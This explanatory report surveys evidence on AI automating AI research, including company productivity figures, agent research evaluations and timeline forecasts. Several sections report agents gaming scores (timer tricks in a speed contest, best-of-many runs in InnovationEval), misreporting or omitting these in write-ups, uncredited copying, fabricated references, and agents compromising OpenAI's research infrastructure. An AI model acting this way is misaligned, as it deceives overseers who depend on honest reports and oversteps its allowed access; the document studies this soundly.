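Claude also needs less supervision. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76 percent in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or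 three days.

The 76 percent figure may be inaccurate because another copy of Claude decides which sessions succeeded. Anthropic's staff also disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. That is a more favorable assessment than open-source maintainers gave the models of 2025.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

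Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. If a model writes 400 lines to do what an engineer would have done in 50, the count is eight times higher for a program that does the same thing.

AI also makes it practical to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because the company would probably never have spent that time on them.

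Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, mainly because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 percent of the week on code and now does that part eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole week's work gets done only about 1.5 times as fast. The same coding speedup would make the researcher four times as productive only if coding had taken up about 86 percent of the week.

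In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. AI helps them with more than coding, so a fourfold increase is possible, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's survey that spring, technical workers reported smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed.

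Neither Anthropic's article nor OpenAI's reports measure the pace of research itself. Anthropic's closest evidence is that new models' time horizons have been growing faster than before. AI's help with research may be one cause, but the companies were also using much more computing power. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects overall progress to lag behind counts like these.

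### Running experiments

AI does especially well when somebody else has set the goal. Before each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

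Those multiples don't carry over to real training runs, because they depend on how inefficient the original code is. But every model started from the same code, so the models can be compared with each other. On this kind of task, Claude went from roughly human level to far above it within a year.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training, when developers shape its skills and behavior. A researcher asked Sol, in a loosely worded prompt, to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. An OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might once have done this work.

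The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a correction from another employee, Jason Liu. Most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu thought this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is a lot of skilled labor, and the task would probably score a 4 on Epoch's scale, but it is much less than inventing a training method.

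OpenAI also tests its models on tasks from its own research, such as debugging, speeding up training and improving another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 57.9 percent on an index of these tests, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scores 56.3 percent and beats Sol on two of the four tests whose results OpenAI lists separately, so small differences on the index probably mean little. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

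### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous fall, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics.

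The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure is equivalent to each researcher keeping about one agent running around the clock. Use is very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used over $7,000.

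"Under human direction" is accurate, because between early 2026 and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that completes a task after a researcher has redirected it twice has saved the researcher time, but someone had to notice that it was going wrong.

OpenAI used Epoch's six categories to sort the text its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. Some teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

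High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. An agent could change six months of work by writing "drop this project". But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide when to scale up or pause a system.

### When review becomes the limit

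Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, much as Chen and Stratton found at firms that adopted coding agents. If an engineer's code used to take colleagues five hours a week to review, eight times as much code would take 40 hours with the same care. The company can hire more reviewers, accept less careful reviews or let AI do some of the reviews.

Anthropic uses AI for part of its code review. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic checked the reviewer against past incidents on its website, claude.ai, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People had already missed all of those bugs, so the result shows that AI is useful as a second reader, but not that it would catch the mistakes people normally catch.

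Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also point out that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work could gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues think automation could also help with checking. Agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers who write less code could spend the time they save on checking.

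A company may also have to slow its agents down because it can't trust them, and coding benchmarks don't predict such delays. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. OpenAI did far less reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, while teams rebuilt their workflows. For two weeks, it paused this training altogether for its latest models intended for release.

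### Can AI choose the next step?

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage over AI in research taste, the skill of choosing what deserves effort, including knowing when to give up on an approach.

To test a small part of it, Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had gone off on a detour. Various models were given only the work up to that point and prompted to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It favored the model's idea 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about five months newer.

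These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the choices were easier to beat. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model that won 64 percent of one and 20 percent of the other would win about 42 percent overall. The researcher couldn't hand over only the bad moments, because nobody knows at the time which ones they are.

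The judge also never saw what would have happened if someone had followed the model's suggestion. Still, every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51 to 64 percent is reasonable evidence that Claude is getting better at this.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts. But somebody had already proposed both ideas and decided what to measure.

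### Is taste a separate obstacle?

One view is that the work people still do matters most, because a model without good judgment about problems can speed up other people's research but can't drive progress by itself. Anthropic takes this objection seriously. It is unsure whether today's training methods can produce such judgment, and it accepts that more data and computing power may not produce what separates a great researcher from a competent one.

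Anthropic replies that taste may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving riddles. It adds that AI research may not need much taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that Claude does well.

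Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, which weakens the second reply. Suppose one idea in twenty is good, and a company has the computing power to try 100. If its researchers come up with 100 ideas, the company can try them all and find the 5 good ones, however poor its judgment. If AI helps them come up with 1,000, choosing at random still finds about 5, but a company with perfect judgment would find all 50 good ones. Good judgment therefore becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to produce, even when every idea is a small one.

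The first reply is stronger, but it probably applies to some decisions much sooner than others. A researcher who picks the wrong next step in debugging often finds out within hours, and a company has thousands of such sessions that a model could learn from. A decision to spend two years on a line of research produces one result, years later, and nobody finds out what the alternative would have achieved. Models have improved fastest where feedback is quick and plentiful, so they will probably learn to make good debugging decisions well before they learn to choose research directions.

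Epoch's list deliberately divides work that needs taste into smaller tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training method, because people disagree so much about taste. AI might take over several of these tasks while people keep choosing the research agenda for years. Taste would then be an obstacle to automating a whole research program, though not necessarily a permanent one. In Anthropic's first demonstration of a complete open-ended project, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

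### What would show that people have handed over the research?

The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models internally rose a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that such usage figures don't measure research progress on their own. They also don't show who is in charge of the work, because a researcher who rejects nine of an agent's ten attempts uses more AI than one who accepts the first.

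Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that AI companies and others could track. The table lists six of the most relevant to delegation, along with factors other than delegation that could produce the same result.

| Measurement | Possible sign of delegation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on code and experiments, more on directing and checking | A project has moved into a different phase |
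| AI's part in major decisions | AI chooses research plans or training runs, and people rarely overrule it | People approve its choices without reading them |
| What agents may do without approval | The list grows to include expensive or risky actions | The company has relaxed its rules to keep up with rivals |
| Teams of AI alone compared with mixed teams | Adding a person no longer improves the result | The test tasks are too tidy |
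| Number of researchers | It falls while research output holds up | The company is short of money |
| Computing as a share of research spending | It rises | The company is training larger models |

The first three are the most informative because they concern what people do and what they let agents do. Headcount alone is a poor guide because demand for research may grow as AI makes it cheaper.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measurements together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions and the share of its work with defects stays low, people may be delegating sensibly, but if that share rises too, they may have given up control too early. To measure defects, a company would have to review finished code and analyses, count the faults, and compare work that people checked closely with work they barely looked at. This takes more effort than most of the other measurements.

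One of the more direct measures of the pace of AI research is how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needs half as much as a year earlier, its methods have become twice as efficient. A large and lasting increase in the rate of improvement would be a sign that AI is speeding up research, although more researchers or more experiments could also raise it.

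Companies could report some of this with little extra work. OpenAI already counts how often people intervene, by task length, and sorts its agents' output by Epoch's categories. If it also reported interventions by category, outsiders could see whether people correct agents as often when the agents are monitoring a training run as when they are proposing the next experiment.

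## Can AI agents carry a research project from question to result?

AI agents now beat skilled people at some research tasks whose results a program can score. They have done much worse at whole projects, where they also have to decide which experiments would answer the question and whether their answer is good.

### Research with a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list three projects from 2026 in which agents outperformed people.

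| Project | What the agents worked on | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun (Prime Intellect, May) | Faster ways to train a small language model | Training speed and the model's quality | Beat the human baseline |
| Automated weak-to-strong researcher (Anthropic, April) | Better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision | The trained model's performance | Beat people in a limited comparison |
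| AIDE² (Weco, July) | The tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments | Scores on separate benchmarks | Beat expert human performance |

The weak-to-strong project addresses a safety problem. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. AIDE² comes closest to AI improving itself. Weco announced it as "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement", but it improved the scaffold around a model rather than the model itself.

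All three projects had a fixed measure of success, which lets an agent make up for poor judgment with a large number of attempts. If only one in a hundred of its ideas works, an agent that tries 500 has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that does, and the scores will show which. Without a score, somebody would have to study all 500 to find out.

Agents can also raise a score without improving the work it is meant to measure. In one contest, the goal is to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the measured time by about 22 percent, partly through tricks such as letting the chip cool for 60 seconds before the timer started. After people removed these tricks, the improvement was 7.6 percent, from the previous record of 1.98 seconds to 1.83. Claude achieved this by starting the training on shrunken images, a well-known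 technique that none of the contest's public solutions had used.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI's most impressive research results are in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In December, as GeekRadar reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

Also in December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. It concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space in a linear way. If you rotate a ball, most lines through its center move, but the axis of rotation stays where it was, so the axis is an invariant subspace. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some smaller part of the space, other than a single point, in place. Claude's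 paper constructs an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The model didn't have to come up with the question or show that it mattered. It was also clear in advance that an answer would be either a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace or an example of one that has none. A proof checker rejects a flawed argument no matter how convincing it sounds, so a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time.

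The problem was still hard, since experts had failed to solve it for decades, and the solution must have taken ingenuity. So it is difficult to argue that AI fails at whole research projects because it can't have original ideas, although the internal model that found the solution may be stronger than the agents in the tests below.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no scoring rule and no published answer, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They worked with two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. Each group wrote down its main question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent then tried to answer the question and write a paper about it, and the researchers graded that paper as they would a conference submission.

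The first question was whether one can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the numbers inside the model. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its predictions can get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such differences make the predictions worse but ignores harmless ones.

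Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for computing, and full access to the web. Each could also hand work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

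The personality paper got 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the TabPFN paper got 1, a strong rejection. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve team members was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance.

They had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was OpenClaw's bug. The original researchers also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The personality agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more widely, a result that interested its reviewer.

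### How the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The most damaging was poor judgment about evidence. The agents tested ideas on small datasets, often artificial or chosen by hand, and dropped any that failed. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then concluded that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

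Dropping an idea after one small experiment was especially harmful because both agents started with their most ambitious ideas. If such an experiment misses a real effect 70 percent of the time, an agent whose two best ideas are both correct will still drop both about half the time and spend the rest of the week on something less interesting.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The scaffold's built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the original researchers, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

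Neither agent abandoned its approach and started over, although the TabPFN agent still had more than 100 hours left when it ran out of things to try. They also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

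The fifth failure was that the agents forgot instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a copy of the model judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with real shifts, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It still failed in much the same way, but it also overspent, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. By the time it began to scale up a promising one, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The first agent had spent too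 little, so the problem seems to be planning, which a bigger budget alone probably wouldn't fix.

### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests agents on a whole research project but still produces a numerical score. An agent has to invent a new way to post-train a language model and beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compares the agent's result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

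On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best result. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many runs overstates how well a method works. If a useless method scores 60 on average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 61.5 on average. The models' records show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). In their write-ups, Fable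 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluations. Those agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and when a copy of the model misreported a result, the main agent caught it. The difference may come from the tasks, since agents in InnovationEval were trying to raise a score, while those in the shadow evaluations were writing for reviewers who could object to overstated claims. Whatever the reason, people would have to check every result in write-ups like those from InnovationEval.

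Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study. They had probably trained on the SDPO paper, so for them the test was more about making a known method work than inventing one. They still fell short of the original result, so a lack of good ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra did best with a partial copy of SDPO, which it presented without mentioning the source. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, much as the TabPFN agent had given up its own ideas.

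According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Anthropic screened prompts to Fable 5 for questions about AI model engineering, among other subjects, and either refused the flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. If this happened during InnovationEval, Fable 5's score may understate its ability to do such research.

### AI papers in peer review

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the developers of the AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology announced that ACL, a top conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

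These acceptances are genuine, but they are weak evidence that AI can do research reliably. Peer review is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to check every line, so a made-up result can easily get through.

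The number of attempts also matters when judging an announced success. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote papers for about $9 each. If each paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer could submit twenty for $180 and have an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. The AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed that they had submitted three papers, but developers don't have to disclose how many they submit.

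Zhang and colleagues produced 117 papers in all, on 13 topics in computer science, using three coding agents in a very simple scaffold. An automated reviewer from Stanford that saw only the manuscripts gave those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. The average for human submissions to ICLR was 5.42. But scores dropped when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and the records of the experiments, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference. Their own inspection turned up these problems:

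| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Codex's papers were the most honest, partly because they attempted so little. Codex often described them as pilot studies, which make modest claims and don't establish much. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster chips for the topics that needed them, its papers didn't improve.

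These models date from early 2026, and $9 is a tiny budget for a research paper, so the results probably understate what agents can do now. But they show that judging research by the manuscript can be misleading. The Stanford reviewer would have accepted 76 percent of the papers that ICLR accepted, but also 52 percent of those that ICLR rejected. The agents in the shadow evaluations could use the same tool. It recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight even though the other reviewers were much more critical.

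### How much can two papers and one method prove?

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two questions and Epoch tested them on one, all from the study of AI models. Three questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The questions were also ambitious. AI companies have many projects that need less originality, such as adapting known settings to a smaller model, and agents already handle many of those.

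The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on an approach of their own. This could have lowered the scores, but probably not enough to give good papers a 1 and a 2. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no such stake, did not accept the papers either. The core team also disclosed a bias of its own, as its members include researchers known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

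The unspent budgets raise a better objection. An agent that stops with more than half its money left hasn't shown what it could do with all of it, and a scaffold could make it continue. In their repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, and most of the failures reappeared.

A better scaffold might still help in other ways. When the team members made their predictions, three of the twelve thought a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to make moderate progress, and eight said maybe. One newer system, *AutoResearch* (2026), had 5 "issue events" in its developers' comparison, while rival systems had between 11 and 27, so careful checking can prevent a lot of errors. It also raised a score for matching images with text from 32.84 to 34.69, but that was a small gain on a fixed measure. Avoiding errors is also easier than deciding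 what is worth finding out. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, it made sweeping changes based on a single run, the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

Newer models do better on many tests, but there is little evidence yet on whether they can complete open-ended projects. The best available evidence comes from FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released on November 19, 2026. Agents get 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 open problems in machine learning. They have to work out how to measure their progress and cannot see the final evaluation. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, none of five leading models reached the "high-performance" level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Synthetic Sciences set that level itself, so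 the models' ranking is more informative than their failure to reach it. In Epoch's tests on its own office work, recent models were weak at designing experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they will repeat shadow evaluations regularly. No follow-up results seem to have come out by early December 2026. Such results would be especially valuable because unpublished papers avoid the problem that spoiled InnovationEval for the newer models. Published discoveries soon end up in training data, and researchers can then no longer use them to test whether a model would have made them.

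AI companies may not need agents to do this kind of research. If most progress comes from improving things that can be measured, agents that are good at raising scores could take over much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to speed up narrow improvements, for example in efficiency, without leading to explosive progress. Their tests don't settle that question, because nobody knows how much of the work at a leading AI company is open-ended.

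### One missing skill or several?

Agents can already search the literature, propose reasonable hypotheses, write the code, run the experiments and write up the results. They still have trouble designing an experiment that could settle the question, telling a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea, and abandoning a project that isn't working. Researchers also can't yet rely on them to report their results fairly.

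These failures seem to have more than one cause. Many could come from an agent's inability to tell how good its research is, which would lead it to drop ideas too soon, stop working too early and oversell what it has. But the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't change course even when reviewers kept telling them the work wasn't good enough. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably knew a method that worked and still couldn't match its results. Agents also failed in different ways, which would be surprising if they all lacked only one skill. Codex's papers were mostly honest but thin, while Kimi Code's were full of invented results.

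The agents therefore seem to lack several skills rather than one, though Kirgis and his coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, got locked into their first conclusions or were shortsighted.

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined the stages of research separately in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* They took 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks and had an agent attempt three parts of each. A score of 1 means the agent's work contained everything on a checklist drawn from the human version.

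| What the agent received | What it had to produce | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers and a general direction | A research idea (best of several) | 0.29 |
| The human researchers' idea | A plan for the experiments | 0.36 |
| The idea, plan and findings | The paper | 0.65 |

The agent did best when people had already made most of the decisions. Its ideas usually combined elements of the papers it had received, and its experiments used common models and standard measures, even when the question required something more specific. It was better at stating an experiment's purpose (0.52) than at choosing the setup (0.31).

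An agent can do good work and still score low here, because two good researchers with the same reading list would also come up with different ideas, and an agent gets no credit for a better one. Si and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, because they needed a model whose training data ended before the papers appeared. Still, the low score for experiment plans is consistent with the other tests' results, since the agent already had the idea and only needed a good way to test it.

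If agents lack several skills, they will probably acquire them at different times. Forgotten page limits and unspent budgets look easiest to fix, because a scaffold can check for both automatically. Learning when to abandon a line of research will probably take longer, because feedback on such decisions is slow and scarce.

AI reviewers could speed up the training of research agents by judging thousands of practice projects. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable reviewer could bring rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their reviewer rejected two bad papers, but they couldn't tell whether it would have accepted a good one. The Stanford reviewer accepts about half of the papers that human reviewers reject, so a model trained on its judgments might mainly learn to write papers that look convincing.

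## When do forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated?

Suppose AI research can run without people once AI meets five more requirements: designing informative experiments, judging its own results, dropping approaches that fail, choosing what to study next and reporting honestly. A forecaster thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of meeting each one by 2030. If the five are independent, the chance that AI meets all of them by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If they all depend on the same progress and are met together, the chance is 50 percent.

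Two forecasters can agree on when each requirement for full automation is likely to be met and still expect full automation at very different times, because they disagree about how correlated the requirements are. Suppose there are five requirements, and both forecasters give each one a 50 percent chance of being met by 2030 and an 87 percent chance by 2040. A forecaster who expects all five to be met together has a median date of 2030 for full automation. If the other treats them as independent, the median is 2040, because five independent requirements with an 87 percent chance each have about a 50 percent chance of all being met.

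Forecasters who extrapolate a single number mostly assume that the requirements for full automation will be met together, while those who list obstacles tend to treat them as separate. The truth is probably in between. A better model tends to improve at many things at once, but some skills need feedback that is slow or scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's general index but perform differently on Epoch's own work, so a single number leaves a lot out.

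### Extrapolating computing power

One older forecasting method is to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that matches people, then work out when developers will be able to afford it. This method leaves almost no gap between automating tasks and automating jobs, because forecasters who use it assume that a model trained with enough computing power can do both.

The date depends heavily on growth rates. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's inputs for a model of this kind with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Epoch estimated that spending would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, multiplying it by 19 to 660 over a decade. The superforecasters expected 6 to 11 percent, which would only double or triple it. They also expected slower improvement in algorithms. Spending has since grown much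 faster than they expected, but that doesn't show that computing power is enough to automate research fully, because an agent that stops with half its budget unspent isn't limited by computing power.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the best-known forecast of automated AI research, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They extrapolated METR's time horizons, then added time for what benchmarks miss, such as working in large codebases without quick feedback. The result depends on whether those delays overlap. Five six-month delays would add two and a half years if they ran one after another, but only six months if they ran in parallel.

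AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supporting document for the AI 2027 scenario, sets separate milestones for automating coding and research. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's whole job with the same advantages in speed and cost.

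The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. His date was later than the December 2028 given by the group's model because he expected the model to have left things out.

The group's dates have since moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had, mainly because it modeled AI's contribution to research differently. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone was now an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

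Time horizons are a poor basis for these dates because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether horizons will keep growing at a steady exponential rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which controls whether that growth speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, and it predicts when 99 percent of AI R&D will be automated, which is short of end-to-end automation.

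In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs the group considered.

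| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The last row uses the uplift from METR's second trial with developers, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value. So even a very large disagreement about how much AI helps today changes the date by only two years, as long as the exponential trend continues.

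Brendan Halstead argued that if sound judgment and trustworthiness are complements to technical skill and improve more slowly, uplift will stop following its trend once they become the bottleneck. The model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60 percent, partly because of unknowns like this. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views.

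### Why forecasts moved in November 2026

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after an investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

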